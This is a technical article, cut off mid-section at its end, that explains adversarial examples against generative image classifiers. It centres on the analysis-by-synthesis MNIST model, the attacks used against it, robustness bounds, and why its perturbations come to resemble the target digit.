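# Semantically meaningful adversarial examples against generative classifiers

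## What are a generative classifier and an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning system gives a wrong answer. The usual illustration is an altered photograph that looks unchanged to people, but that a classifier (a program that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes) now puts in an absurd class. In other cases, people can see the change too. Suppose someone alters the pixels of a handwritten 4 until a classifier outputs 9, and the changes happen to draw a faint bar across the open top of the 4. People hesitate over the result, and some of them also say 9. Here it is much less obvious than with the photograph that the classifier has made a mistake.

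*Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reported digits altered by attacks in roughly this way for its analysis-by-synthesis (ABS) model. ABS is a generative classifier, which means it learns what images of each class look like and picks the class that best explains the input.

This research often uses three sets of small labelled images. MNIST contains 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains colour photographs of the digits on house fronts. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, such as frogs and airplanes.

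### Two ways to classify an image

Write x for the image and y for the class. A discriminative classifier learns p(y|x), the probability of each class given the image, directly from labelled examples. Most image-recognition networks work this way: pixels go in, and one probability per class comes out. A generative classifier learns p(x|y) instead, the probability of the image given the class, and needs Bayes' rule to turn that into a label:

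p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

Here p(y) is the prior, the probability of class y before seeing the image. The denominator p(x) is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which class the classifier picks, and people usually write the rule as p(y|x) ∝ p(x|y) p(y). According to *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025), the usual assumption is that all classes have the same prior. In that case the prior doesn't affect the choice either, and the classifier picks the class with the highest p(x|y).

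Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, explain generative classifiers with an example about earthquakes. A seismologist who has one model of how type A earthquakes arise and another for type B can check which model describes the recorded data better, and from that compute the probability of each type. A drawback of generative classifiers is the computation they need, since they have to evaluate p(x|y) once for every class.

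Generative classifiers can also be less accurate than discriminative ones. *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with naive Bayes, a simple generative classifier that treats the parts of an input as independent once the class is known. With enough data, logistic regression had the lower error, though naive Bayes could reach its own, higher minimum error with less data. Kingma and Welling attribute the higher error to the stronger assumptions that generative models make about the data, which are nearly always wrong to some degree.

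Generative classifiers then fell out of favour as deep learning took over. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) tries to revive them and gives the main intuition in their favour, which is that discriminative training can succeed on a few features that happen to predict the label, whereas a generative model has to account for the whole image. A few odd pixels might therefore not be enough to fool a generative classifier, but this is unproven. The whole image includes the background, and nothing so far guarantees that the parts people look at weigh most in the score.

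### Likelihoods, autoencoders and the ELBO

For a fixed image x, the likelihood of class y is p(x|y), the probability (or, often, probability density) that the model assigns to x if the class is y. This number can be extremely small for an image with hundreds of pixels, so researchers take logarithms and compare classes. Suppose an image has a log-likelihood of −100 under "4" and −103 under "9", both classes are equally common, and every other class is far behind. The image is then about e³ ≈ 20 times more likely under "4" than under "9", and Bayes' rule gives "4" a probability of about 95%. To flip the label, an attacker must close the gap of 3 by lowering the image's log-likelihood under "4", raising it under "9", or both.

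The scores inside a discriminative network have no such reading. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, build a method for detecting attacks on this difference. If a generative classifier labels an altered cat as a dog, they reason, then either the image really is ambiguous or, under a perfect generative model, its score as a dog will be suspiciously low for a dog, and the system can reject it. (Real models are not perfect, so there is a third possibility, which is that the model gives a high "dog" score to something no person would take for a dog.)

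Many modern generative models cannot compute p(x|y) exactly. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, is the one that matters most here. It consists of two neural networks. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code z, which might come to capture things like slant or stroke thickness. The decoder turns a code back into an image. To get the exact likelihood of an image, one would have to go through every possible code and add up how likely the decoder is to produce the image from it, weighted by how common the code is. That sum is out of reach, so the VAE works with a quantity that can never exceed the log-likelihood, the evidence lower bound or ELBO:

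log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term on the right measures how well the decoder rebuilds the image, averaged over codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z|x). If the decoder's output is a normal distribution around a reconstructed image, as in Schott and colleagues' model, this term is (constants aside) minus the squared pixel difference between the image and its reconstruction. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, to penalise codes that are unusual under the prior p(z). An image therefore gets a high ELBO if the decoder can rebuild it closely from a fairly ordinary code.

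A classifier with one VAE per class computes an ELBO for each class and compares these as though they were log-likelihoods. Classifiers that use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, do the same. The bound may be close to the true log-likelihood for one class and far below it for another, so the class with the highest ELBO may not have the highest likelihood.

### Changing a label within a budget

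Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each image x that a network classified correctly, they searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r a wrong label of their choice. They found one for every image they tried, and the changes were hard to see. On MNIST, random noise with a standard deviation of 1 (as large as the whole range from white to black) made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero.

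The source label is the label that was correct before the attack. In an untargeted attack any wrong label will do, while in a targeted attack the attacker picks a specific wrong label, called the target class. Most later work uses the definition in Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which counts an altered image as adversarial if the classifier gets it wrong and it lies within a distance ε of the original, called the perturbation budget. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from essentially this idea.

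A budget needs a way of measuring distance. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three common choices. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square every pixel's change, add the squares, take the root. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. For an MNIST digit of 784 pixels, with brightness running from 0 to 1, they come apart like this:

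| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from white to black | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 25 pixels change by 0.2 each | 25 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| All 784 pixels change by 0.3 each | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |

An L-infinity budget of 0.3, which is standard on MNIST, allows the change in the last row but forbids the single black pixel. An L2 budget of 1.5, which Schott and colleagues used on the same digits, does the reverse. Whether a change counts as "small" therefore depends on the norm, and Carlini and Wagner state that none of the three norms perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person.

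### Kinds of attack

A minimal attack looks for the smallest change that flips the label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Its output lies on the classifier's boundary, where two classes are nearly tied. Even if a classifier matched human perception perfectly, people would split about evenly over how to label the images from a minimal attack on it, so such attacks should not be expected to produce clear 9s.

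A budget-limited attack fixes ε beforehand and makes the classifier as wrong as possible within that budget. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a version that needs very little computation, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the classifier's loss (the error score that training reduces), then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises it. Projected gradient descent does this in many small steps and pulls the image back whenever it leaves the budget. Such attacks can end far beyond the boundary. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, one of Goodfellow and colleagues' networks misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. If an attack on some classifier can produce a 9 that people fully accept, an attack that pushes for confidence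 is more likely to find it.

Other attacks start from noise. The Boundary Attack in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) begins with random pixels that the classifier already labels wrongly. It then takes random steps that drift toward the original image, rejecting any that would restore the correct label. The result is much the same as that of a minimal attack, but the search approaches it from the wrongly labelled side. The targeted version starts from an image that the classifier already puts in the target class, such as a real 9. If the search stops too early, traces of that 9 may remain, and they would not be evidence of what the classifier has learned.

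Schott and colleagues also used noise without an original image, raising the score of one class until the classifier was at least 90% confident. The resulting image has no source label, so researchers can only ask people whether they can see the digit.

Attacks also differ in the access they need. A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its parameters, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker knows less and may only be able to submit images and see the labels, which is enough for the Boundary Attack. Access matters when judging robustness because an attack shows only that a change of a certain size is enough to fool the classifier, and it may have missed a smaller one. Gradient-based attacks tend to fail when a classifier's gradients are missing or misleading, which makes the classifier look more robust than it is. If an attack makes a large, visible change,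 the reason can therefore be a weak attack as well as a robust classifier. Carlini and colleagues warn that closer testing showed the evaluations of most proposed defences to be faulty or incomplete.

Adversarial training is the best-known defence, and it works on discriminative networks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state it as a problem with two nested parts:

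min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack that finds the change δ, within the budget, that raises the loss L the most. The outer part adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower the loss on the altered image. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their MNIST network kept an accuracy of more than 89% and their CIFAR-10 network 46%. The label y stays fixed throughout, and nobody checks that it still applies to the altered image. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as a heuristic labeller that copies labels from nearby points. If the change has turned a 4 into a 9, the network learns to label a 9 as a 4.

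### When the true label moves

The usual definition assumes that a small enough change leaves the true label the same. Szegedy and colleagues stated this as fact. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) includes it in the definition of an adversarial example and notes that researchers usually enforce it by limiting the norm of the change. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues count an answer as a mistake if it differs from the label people gave the clean image, and they say explicitly that they are assuming their changes are too small to alter the true class.

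Assuming that changes within the budget preserve an image's class seems safe for photographs and tiny budgets, but less so for MNIST, where budgets are much larger. Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people have no difficulty reading digits whose pixels have each moved by up to 0.25, which is surely true for most changes of that size. To find exceptions, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, altered digits toward similar-looking digits of another class, without consulting any classifier, and showed the results to a panel. An attack succeeded if more than 70% of the panel agreed on a new label. Their automated method succeeded on 21% of digits with an L-infinity budget of 0.3, and changes made by hand succeeded on 88% with a budget of 0.4. No unaltered digits met the same criterion. So even if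 nearly every change within a budget preserves the digit, a few may still turn it into another. The study of semantically meaningful attacks begins with the classifiers for which attackers end up finding such changes.

For such a classifier, a flipped label does not settle what has happened to the image. Somebody has to ask people. The label a panel gives under a stated agreement rule is the human label, and for a 4 attacked toward 9 it can come out in three ways:

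- People still say 4. This is the ordinary adversarial example, and the classifier is on its own.
- People are divided, and no label reaches the agreed threshold. The image is ambiguous.
- People agree on some other label. The image is relabelled. If the new label is 9, the one the classifier gives, *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) calls the attack deflected, on the ground that such an image "can hardly be called adversarial anymore". (Not everyone would accept that; *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) points out that the field has no standard definition.)

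An attack is semantically meaningful if people see its output as the target class, or as ambiguous between the source and target classes. A 4 altered so that the classifier calls it 9 does not qualify if people call it 7. People may also disagree about an altered 4 because it looks like something between a 4 and a 9, or because noise has made it unreadable. Only a split between 4 and 9 suggests that the attack has found something people recognise. In their formal definitions, Tramèr and colleagues use a separate "garbage" label for inputs that nobody could sensibly classify.

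An image's group can depend on how much agreement the rule requires. If six out of ten people label an image 9 and four label it 4, the image is ambiguous under a rule that requires 70% agreement, but relabelled under a simple majority.

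## What do attacks on the analysis-by-synthesis digit classifier look like?

The smallest change that makes an ordinary network misread a digit usually looks like faint smudges on the original digit. Schott and colleagues noticed that the smallest changes that fool their ABS model often look like the beginnings of another digit. They claimed that no earlier neural network had combined good accuracy on MNIST with attacks whose results made sense to people, even though many researchers considered the dataset too easy to be interesting.

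An earlier draft of the paper, *Robust Perception through Analysis by Synthesis* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), has somewhat different models and weaker attacks. Comparing the two versions is useful because some of the results changed a lot.

### One autoencoder per digit

The ABS model consists of ten VAEs, one for each digit, trained only on images of that digit. To classify an image, the program searches each VAE for the eight-number code that best explains the image, then picks the digit whose VAE reaches the highest ELBO.

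A VAE's encoder could supply a code much faster than a search can, but it is a neural network that an attacker could fool, so Schott and colleagues use the encoders only during training. At test time, the draft's version tries 10,000 random codes per digit for each image, keeps the best code for each digit, and improves it with 20 steps of gradient descent. Because this search is repeated for every digit and every image, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, expresses doubt that the method can scale to datasets with many classes.

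The last step turns the ten scores into probabilities. Networks normally do this with a softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by the total. ABS adds a constant η to every term:

p(y|x) = (exp(α·ℓ_y) + η) / Σ_c (exp(α·ℓ_c) + η)

Here ℓ_y is the best ELBO found for class y, and α is a scaling factor. The offset never changes which digit scores highest, but it changes the model's confidence on images that fit no digit. Suppose an image fits every digit poorly, with an exponentiated score of 10⁻⁸ for "1" and 10⁻¹² for every other digit. An ordinary softmax would assign 99.9% confidence to "1". With ABS's offset of 0.000039, the confidence is 10%, the same as guessing at random. Schott and colleagues chose the offset so that the median confidence on ordinary test digits is 90%.

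A variant called Binary ABS uses the same weights but first turns every pixel brighter than 0.5 white and every other pixel black. Clean MNIST digits lose little from this, since nearly all their pixels are already close to black or white.

### Many attacks, and one made to measure

ABS is hard to attack with gradients because it finds its label through a search that an attacker can't simply differentiate. Schott and colleagues therefore tried many kinds of attack on it. Some add noise until the label flips. They also used the Boundary Attack and a new attack of the same kind, designed to change as few pixels as possible. Other attacks estimate the gradient by slightly changing the input and recording how the scores change. Transfer attacks compute a change that fools a plain network, then scale it up or down to find the smallest version that also fools ABS.

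For each image, they kept the smallest successful change found by any attack, then reported the median over all images. An attack that does badly on most digits can still find the smallest change for a few, so the combined median can be lower than that of any single attack.

They also designed an attack specifically for ABS, called Latent Descent. On a 4, it works like this:

1. Run the usual search, and note the score of each digit.
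2. Pick the wrong digit with the highest score, say 9.
3. Take the best reconstruction of the image from the VAE for 9s. This is roughly the most similar 9 that this VAE can draw.
4. Blend a tiny amount of that 9 into the image.
5. Repeat until the label flips.

Each round replaces x with (1 − s)x + s·x̃, where x̃ is the reconstructed 9. The step size s is 0.0001 in the draft.

Latent Descent blends a picture of a 9 into the 4 by construction, so if people find the resulting image 9-like, that is partly due to the attack rather than the classifier. The Boundary Attack is a better test because it doesn't use the VAEs' reconstructions. In the draft, Schott and colleagues ran it on ABS without binarisation and on the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. They found the resulting images meaningful for ABS, but couldn't tell what the changes to the other network's digits were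 supposed to mean. The attack alone can't easily explain this difference, because it was the same for both classifiers.

### Distance and meaning

These are the median L2 distances in the published paper, with the authors' impression of the images:

| Classifier | Median L2 distance | How the changes look to Schott and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.1 | Barely visible |
| Binary ABS | 1.3 | Clearly visible, often meaningful |
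| Adversarially trained network | 1.4 | Clearly visible, meaning unclear |
| ABS | 2.3 | Clearly visible, often meaningful |

An L2 distance of 2.3 is enough to draw a bar two pixels thick and ten pixels long at half brightness, which on a 28-by-28 image is large enough to be a stroke of a digit. An attacker limited to a distance of 1.1 can only turn a single black pixel fully white or make fainter changes to many pixels.

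Schott and colleagues call the attacked digits for binary ABS meaningful and those for the adversarially trained network not meaningful, even though the binary ABS digits are closer to the originals. Binary ABS is therefore a counterexample to the idea that attacks on ABS are meaningful because the model forces the attacker to make large changes.

Thresholding may be part of the explanation. To flip a pixel for Binary ABS, an attacker only has to raise it from 0 to just above 0.5, because the model then rounds it up to 1. Seven such changes add up to an L2 distance of 1.3. But the VAEs receive seven pixels that have changed from black to white, which is a distance of 2.6 and close to what it takes to fool ordinary ABS. So the two ABS models may be about equally hard to fool if distance is measured on the images their VAEs receive. Either way, we can't tell from the L2 distance alone whether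 a change means anything to people.

ABS is only 8% accurate under L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also singles out L-infinity as the weak spot of ABS. This isn't very surprising, because such a budget allows an L2 distance of up to 8.4, more than three times the median distance that fools ABS.

Binarisation removes most of this problem for any classifier, because a black pixel raised by 0.3 is still black after thresholding. In the draft, Schott and colleagues put the same thresholding in front of a plain network, which then kept at least 74% accuracy against every L-infinity attack they ran at a budget of 0.3. The adversarially trained network, which was built for this budget, kept at least 95%. The changes that fooled the binarised plain network were fairly large, but Schott and colleagues saw no meaning in them. A classifier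 can therefore do well under L-infinity for reasons unrelated to what digits look like.

The ranking changes again when the attacker can change a few pixels by any amount. The draft's few-pixel attack had to change a median of about 6 pixels to fool the adversarially trained network, 11 for the plain network and 27 for binarised ABS. Adversarial training against small changes to every pixel apparently made the network more vulnerable to large changes in a few.

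Schott and colleagues also included a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no neural network. It stores the training images and gives a new image the label of the most similar one. Attacks on it also sometimes produce blends of two digits, which Schott and colleagues say happens "almost by design". To change the label from 4 to 9, the attacker has to bring the image closer to some stored 9 than to every stored 4, and mixing in some of that 9 is a direct way to do it.

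The ABS images don't necessarily show that the classifier has learned anything deep about how people write digits, because comparing the input with examples of each class may be enough to produce blends of two digits. One could object that a nearest-neighbour classifier resembles a crude generative one, since it also depends on how well each class accounts for the whole image. ABS does improve accuracy, as the draft's version without binarisation classified 99.0% of clean digits correctly, against 94.3% for nearest neighbour.

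### Starting from noise

All of these attacks start from a real digit or end close to one, so even a bad result looks like a digit. The test that starts from random noise avoids this problem. Schott and colleagues used it to search for images that a classifier would label "1" with at least 90% confidence.

For the plain network and the adversarially trained one, this produced images that nobody could recognise as a 1 or anything else. Schott and colleagues list this result among their main criticisms of adversarial training. ABS did not give high confidence to unrecognisable images.

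The offset in the softmax does not fully explain this. Schott and colleagues gave the other networks the same kind of offset, also tuned to a median confidence of 90% on clean digits, and it didn't protect them. But the offset does determine how hard the test is for ABS. By the formula above, 90% confidence requires an exponentiated score of at least 80 times η, which is also roughly what the median test digit reaches. Noise can therefore reach 90% confidence only if the attacker turns it into something that the VAE for 1s fits about as well as the model fits a typical digit. In an ordinary network, a high score doesn't require a good fit in this way, and an attacker can often push the score far beyond that of any real digit.

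The test therefore depends on whether every image the VAE for 1s can explain well looks like a 1. With a code of eight numbers, this seems mostly true.

### Would a better attack find less meaningful images?

A weak attack overshoots, and a change that is larger than necessary has more room to look like something.

Mądry and colleagues had shown L2 attacks on the adversarially trained network whose results seemed to begin to make sense to people. In the draft, Schott and colleagues attacked the same network with gradients and got a median distance of 0.011 (the draft divides distances by the number of pixels, so these figures are much smaller than those in the table). The Boundary Attack reduced the median to 0.002, and the results no longer seemed meaningful. ABS without binarisation had a median of 0.007 on the same scale, so with gradient attacks alone, the adversarially trained network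 would have looked more robust than ABS.

To some extent, the same has already happened to ABS. In the draft, the binarised model looked more robust than the unbinarised one (0.011 against 0.007), but in the published paper it is clearly less robust in L2. Without binarisation, ABS kept at least 61% accuracy against each of the draft's L-infinity attacks at a budget of 0.3, compared with 8% in the published paper. The models also changed between the two versions, so stronger attacks may not account for the whole difference.

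Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, then built an attack that gets usable gradients from the search. It first finds the best code for the image, then repeats the last five steps of the search while tracking how the final code depends on the pixels. They tested it on 100 images with a rebuilt ABS model that only distinguished 3s from 5s.

With eight-number codes, their attack needed an average L2 distance of 4.85, compared with 6.16 for an attack based on Latent Descent. Their pixels run from −1 to 1, so these distances would be about 2.4 and 3.1 on the usual 0-to-1 scale. Latent Descent alone can therefore find changes considerably larger than necessary. These results don't show that the published median of 2.3 is too high, because Schott and colleagues also used many other attacks and let the attacker choose any of nine wrong digits.

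The new images also looked closer to the original digits. Chen and colleagues suspect that Latent Descent produces blurry images because it stays close to what a VAE can generate, and VAE outputs are blurry. They didn't ask anyone to label either set of images, so it's unclear whether the smaller changes still suggest the other digit.

They also found that longer codes made ABS easier to fool. With 32 numbers instead of eight, the average distance fell to 3.90, and the VAE trained on 3s could reconstruct attacked images of the other digit rather well. How well that VAE reconstructs an image is then no longer good evidence of whether the image is a 3. If attacks on ABS are meaningful because each VAE can reconstruct only its own digit, the VAEs have to stay fairly limited, and a more powerful generative model could make the classifier worse.

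Schott and colleagues also estimate how small a successful change could be. Moving an image of a 4 by some distance can take it at most that much further from its best reconstruction as a 4, and at most that much closer to the nearest 9 the model can generate. If those two distances start at 3 and 7, and we ignore the penalty for unusual codes, no change smaller than 2 can make the 9 fit better. In practice, this is an estimate and not a guarantee, because the program may fail to find the best codes.

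### "Could belong to either class"

In the published paper, Schott and colleagues count adversarial examples as meaningful if they start to look like samples that "could belong to either class". In the draft, they place these examples on the perceptual boundary between the original digit and the new one.

Both descriptions are of ambiguous images, and neither implies that people would agree on the new label. Minimal attacks can't be expected to produce that agreement, because they stop near the classifier's decision boundary. To learn whether people would eventually call an attacked 4 a 9, one would have to keep changing the image past that boundary and ask them.

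Schott and colleagues didn't ask people about the undecided images either, but judged the meaning by eye. They picked the examples they showed at random, and also sorted the attacked digits into four groups by distance and drew random examples from each. Even in the group with the smallest changes, they found the ABS images meaningful. Random selection kept them from showing only their best cases, but they could still have seen a 9 in a smudged 4 because they knew the classifier had answered 9.

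The appendix has more randomly drawn examples but no labelling study. Nobody unaware of the classifier's answer was asked to identify the digits, and there was no agreement rule for rejecting images as not meaningful. Later researchers compared ABS with human answers, but on images they had made in other ways.

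## Why would an attack on a generative classifier draw the other class?

ABS scores an image by comparing it with pictures that its own VAEs can draw, and this comparison explains much of why attacks on it look like digits. For a given image x, let G_c be the best reconstruction that the VAE for class c can offer. Leaving out a constant that is the same for every class, Schott and colleagues write the score of class c as

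ℓ_c(x) = −K_c − ‖G_c − x‖² / (2σ²)

K_c is the KL penalty from the ELBO. It grows as the code becomes more unusual, so −K_c is a prior term that favours reconstructions from ordinary codes. ‖G_c − x‖ is the L2 distance between the image and the reconstruction. σ is the standard deviation of the normal distribution that the decoder puts around each reconstruction, and it is the same for every pixel and class.

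### Which pixels should the attacker change?

Suppose the image is a 4 and the attacker wants the label 9. The attacker has to raise the gap ℓ_9 − ℓ_4 above zero, and the gradient of this gap gives the direction that raises it fastest. For a single class, the gradient of the score is (G_c − x)/σ², which points from the image straight to the reconstruction. For the gap, we subtract one gradient from the other:

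(G_9 − x)/σ² − (G_4 − x)/σ² = (G_9 − G_4)/σ²

The image x cancels, leaving the best 9 minus the best 4. Suppose a pixel on the bar that closes the top of the 9 has a brightness of 0.9 in G_9 and 0.1 in G_4, so the attacker should brighten it. Pixels on the stem that both digits share are bright in both reconstructions, and background pixels are black in both, so the attacker should leave them alone. The attack therefore faintly draws the parts that only the 9 has and partly erases the parts that only the 4 has.

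This leaves out that G_9 and G_4 also change with x, because the best codes change. For very small changes in x, the change in codes barely affects the score, because the search has already found the highest-scoring code and the score is nearly flat around its maximum.

An attack doesn't need gradients to end up with the same picture. If the reconstructions stay fixed, the images for which the 4 and the 9 tie form a flat surface at right angles to the line from G_4 to G_9. The shortest way to a flat surface is straight at it, which again means moving along G_9 − G_4. A good minimal L2 attack such as the Boundary Attack should therefore find roughly this change even though it only sees labels. (Latent Descent moves along G_9 − x instead, which is nearly the same thing as long as the original image is close to its own reconstruction.)

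With an L-infinity budget, the perturbation should look noisier, because the best small step moves every pixel by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of G_9 − G_4. A background pixel where the two reconstructions differ by 0.001 can therefore change as much as a pixel on the bar.

### How is a discriminative network different?

A discriminative network also has a gap between two scores, and that gap has a gradient, but nothing in the network's structure makes this gradient a difference between two images. Training pushes the outputs on the training images toward the right labels and leaves the gradients around those images fairly unconstrained. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that loss gradients can diverge a lot even when the loss values hardly differ. The effect is visible in standard networks,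 where raising the score of a class generally produces a grainy version of the original image (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019, *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*).

A gradient can also look strange when the model is correct. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) gives a toy example in which every data point consists of two numbers, y + e and e, where y is the quantity to predict and e is a disturbance. The best linear model subtracts the second number from the first, so its weights, which are also its gradient, are (1, −1). The second weight is −1 because it cancels the disturbance, even though y affects only the first number.

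A generative classifier doesn't avoid this. If we turn the example into two classes, y = −1 and y = 1, and give each class a decoder that can add any disturbance e, the decoder for y = −1 reproduces the point (−1, 0) exactly. The closest point that the other decoder can produce is (0, −1), and the difference between the two points is again (1, −1). So the gradient of a generative classifier only has to be the difference between two points the decoders can produce, and it doesn't have to isolate the feature that defines the class. In this case that is good enough, since (0, −1) does belong to the other class.

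Perfect generative and discriminative classifiers also do not differ in principle. In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) prove that if a classifier knows the true distribution of every class, including for slightly noisy images, its gradient is a combination of the gradients of the class likelihoods. A discriminative network that had somehow learned the same probabilities would have the same gradient. The difference arises when the classifiers are imperfect, because the formula for ABS ties the gradient to pictures even where the model is wrong.

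### How far does the image have to move?

Let d_4 be the distance from the image to the closest 4 that the model can draw, and d_9 the distance to the closest 9. Suppose the prior terms are equal, so that only distances matter. As in the earlier estimate for ABS, a change of size ε adds at most ε to d_4 and takes at most ε off d_9 (this is the triangle inequality), so a flip requires

ε ≥ (d_9 − d_4) / 2

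If the distances are 2 and 6, no change smaller than 2 can flip the label.

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, prove the same bound for classifiers that store example images, called prototypes, and give each new image the class of the closest one. With equal prior terms, ABS is such a classifier, and its prototypes are all the images its decoders can draw.

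An attacker can flip the label at exactly 2 only if one change moves the image directly away from the 4 and directly toward the 9. That requires the image to lie on the straight line between them. Suppose instead that the two reconstructions lie at right angles as seen from the image, and that both stay fixed. They are then √(2² + 6²) = √40 ≈ 6.32 apart. Voráček and Hein give the exact distance to the boundary between two prototypes:

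(d_9² − d_4²) / (2‖G_9 − G_4‖) = (36 − 4) / (2√40) ≈ 2.53

This distance is never below the simple bound, because the numerator equals (d_9 − d_4)(d_9 + d_4) and the two reconstructions are at most d_9 + d_4 apart.

If the attacker keeps going in the same direction, the distances develop like this:

| Size of the change | Distance to the 4 | Distance to the 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| 2.53 (the label flips) | 3.69 | 3.69 |
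| 5.06 | 6.00 | 2.00 |

When the classification flips, the image is equally far from both reconstructions and further from either than the original was from its own, as one would expect of an ambiguous image. A minimal attack stops there. To bring the image as close to the 9 as the original was to the 4, the attacker must move it a distance of at least 4, even when heading straight for the 9. Fully swapping the original's distances to the 4 and the 9 takes a change of 5.06, exactly twice the distance to the boundary.

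The probability of a 9 can be high long before the image looks like one. With σ = 1, only these two classes and an ordinary softmax, a change of 2.88 gives the 9 a probability of 90%, but the image is 3.4 from the 9 and 4.0 from the 4, so it isn't close to either. The offset in ABS's softmax exists partly to prevent confidence in images like this. An attacker who wants people to see a 9 should therefore aim for a small distance to G_9 rather than a high probability.

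### What does the guarantee for ABS cover?

Equal prior terms are a simplification. Schott and colleagues keep the prior terms in their bound, and assume the worst about them: the 9 gets the smallest penalty that any code can have, K_min. Setting their limit on how far the score of the 4 can fall equal to their limit on how far the score of the 9 can rise gives

ε = (d_9² − d_4² − 2σ²(K_4 − K_min)) / (2(d_9 + d_4))

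(The paper's printed formula doesn't square the distance to the other class, which looks like a slip.) If the 4 also has the smallest possible penalty, the formula reduces to (d_9 − d_4)/2. The guarantee is weaker for a 4 that needs an unusual code. If the extra penalty, 2σ²(K_4 − K_min), is 8 in the example above, the bound falls from 2 to (36 − 4 − 8)/16 = 1.5.

Across the MNIST test set, the mean guarantee for ABS is 0.690 in L2, compared with a median of 2.3 for the attacks that Schott and colleagues found. Some of this gap exists because the bound is pessimistic. It assumes the attacker can make one change that is ideal for leaving the 4 and a different one that is ideal for approaching the 9. Schott and colleagues note that using a single change for both might tighten the bound.

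A change of 0.690 is enough to turn one black pixel light grey. The plain network's median attack had a size of 1.1 and was barely visible, so the guarantee doesn't rule out equally inconspicuous attacks on ABS. A bound on the size of a change doesn't determine what the change looks like, so the case for meaningful attacks has to rest on the direction of the gradient.

Classifiers built on diffusion models have a similar score. They add noise to the image, use the model to remove it on the assumption that the image belongs to class c, and average the squared distance between the result and the original over many noise levels. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, prove that such a classifier's probabilities can only change gradually as the image changes. Their basic guarantee has an average radius of 0.156 in L2, far below the robustness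 that earlier researchers had measured with attacks. But the simple formula for the gradient doesn't carry over, because the denoised image is a network's output and hasn't been optimized to match the original as closely as possible. Since the network takes the noisy image as input, the gradient also depends on how its output changes with each pixel.

### What has to be true for this to work?

The argument needs three conditions before G_9 − G_4 looks to people like the difference between a 9 and a 4:

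- The classifier finds the best code for each class, or comes close.
- The best reconstruction for each class looks like a member of that class.
- The features that people use to tell the classes apart also decide which likelihood is higher.

#### Finding the best code

If a classifier took its codes from the VAE's encoder instead of searching for them, those codes would generally not maximize the score, so the gradient would include an extra term for how the encoder's code changes with each pixel. An attacker could then lower the score for the 4 by making the encoder output a worse code, without making the image look any less like a 4.

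*Alleviating Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders with MCMC* (2022) starts from the hypothesis that attacks on a VAE work similarly, by moving the code to a region that is improbable given the image. The proposed defence moves the code back using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves among codes and favours probable ones. One of the supporting results holds only for vanishingly small attacks.

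ABS avoids the encoder, but its search is still approximate, even with the published version's 8,000 random codes and 50 gradient steps per class. If the search misses the best 4, it overestimates d_4 and the simple bound is too low, which is harmless, but if it misses the best 9, it overestimates d_9 and the bound is too high, which overstates the model's robustness. Schott and colleagues argue that their estimates are very close to the true optimum because the codes are short and the score varies smoothly with them.

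#### Drawing only members of the class

Even with a perfect search, G_9 might not look like a 9. The VAE for 9s was trained only on 9s, but its decoder can still produce other images when given a code unlike those in training.

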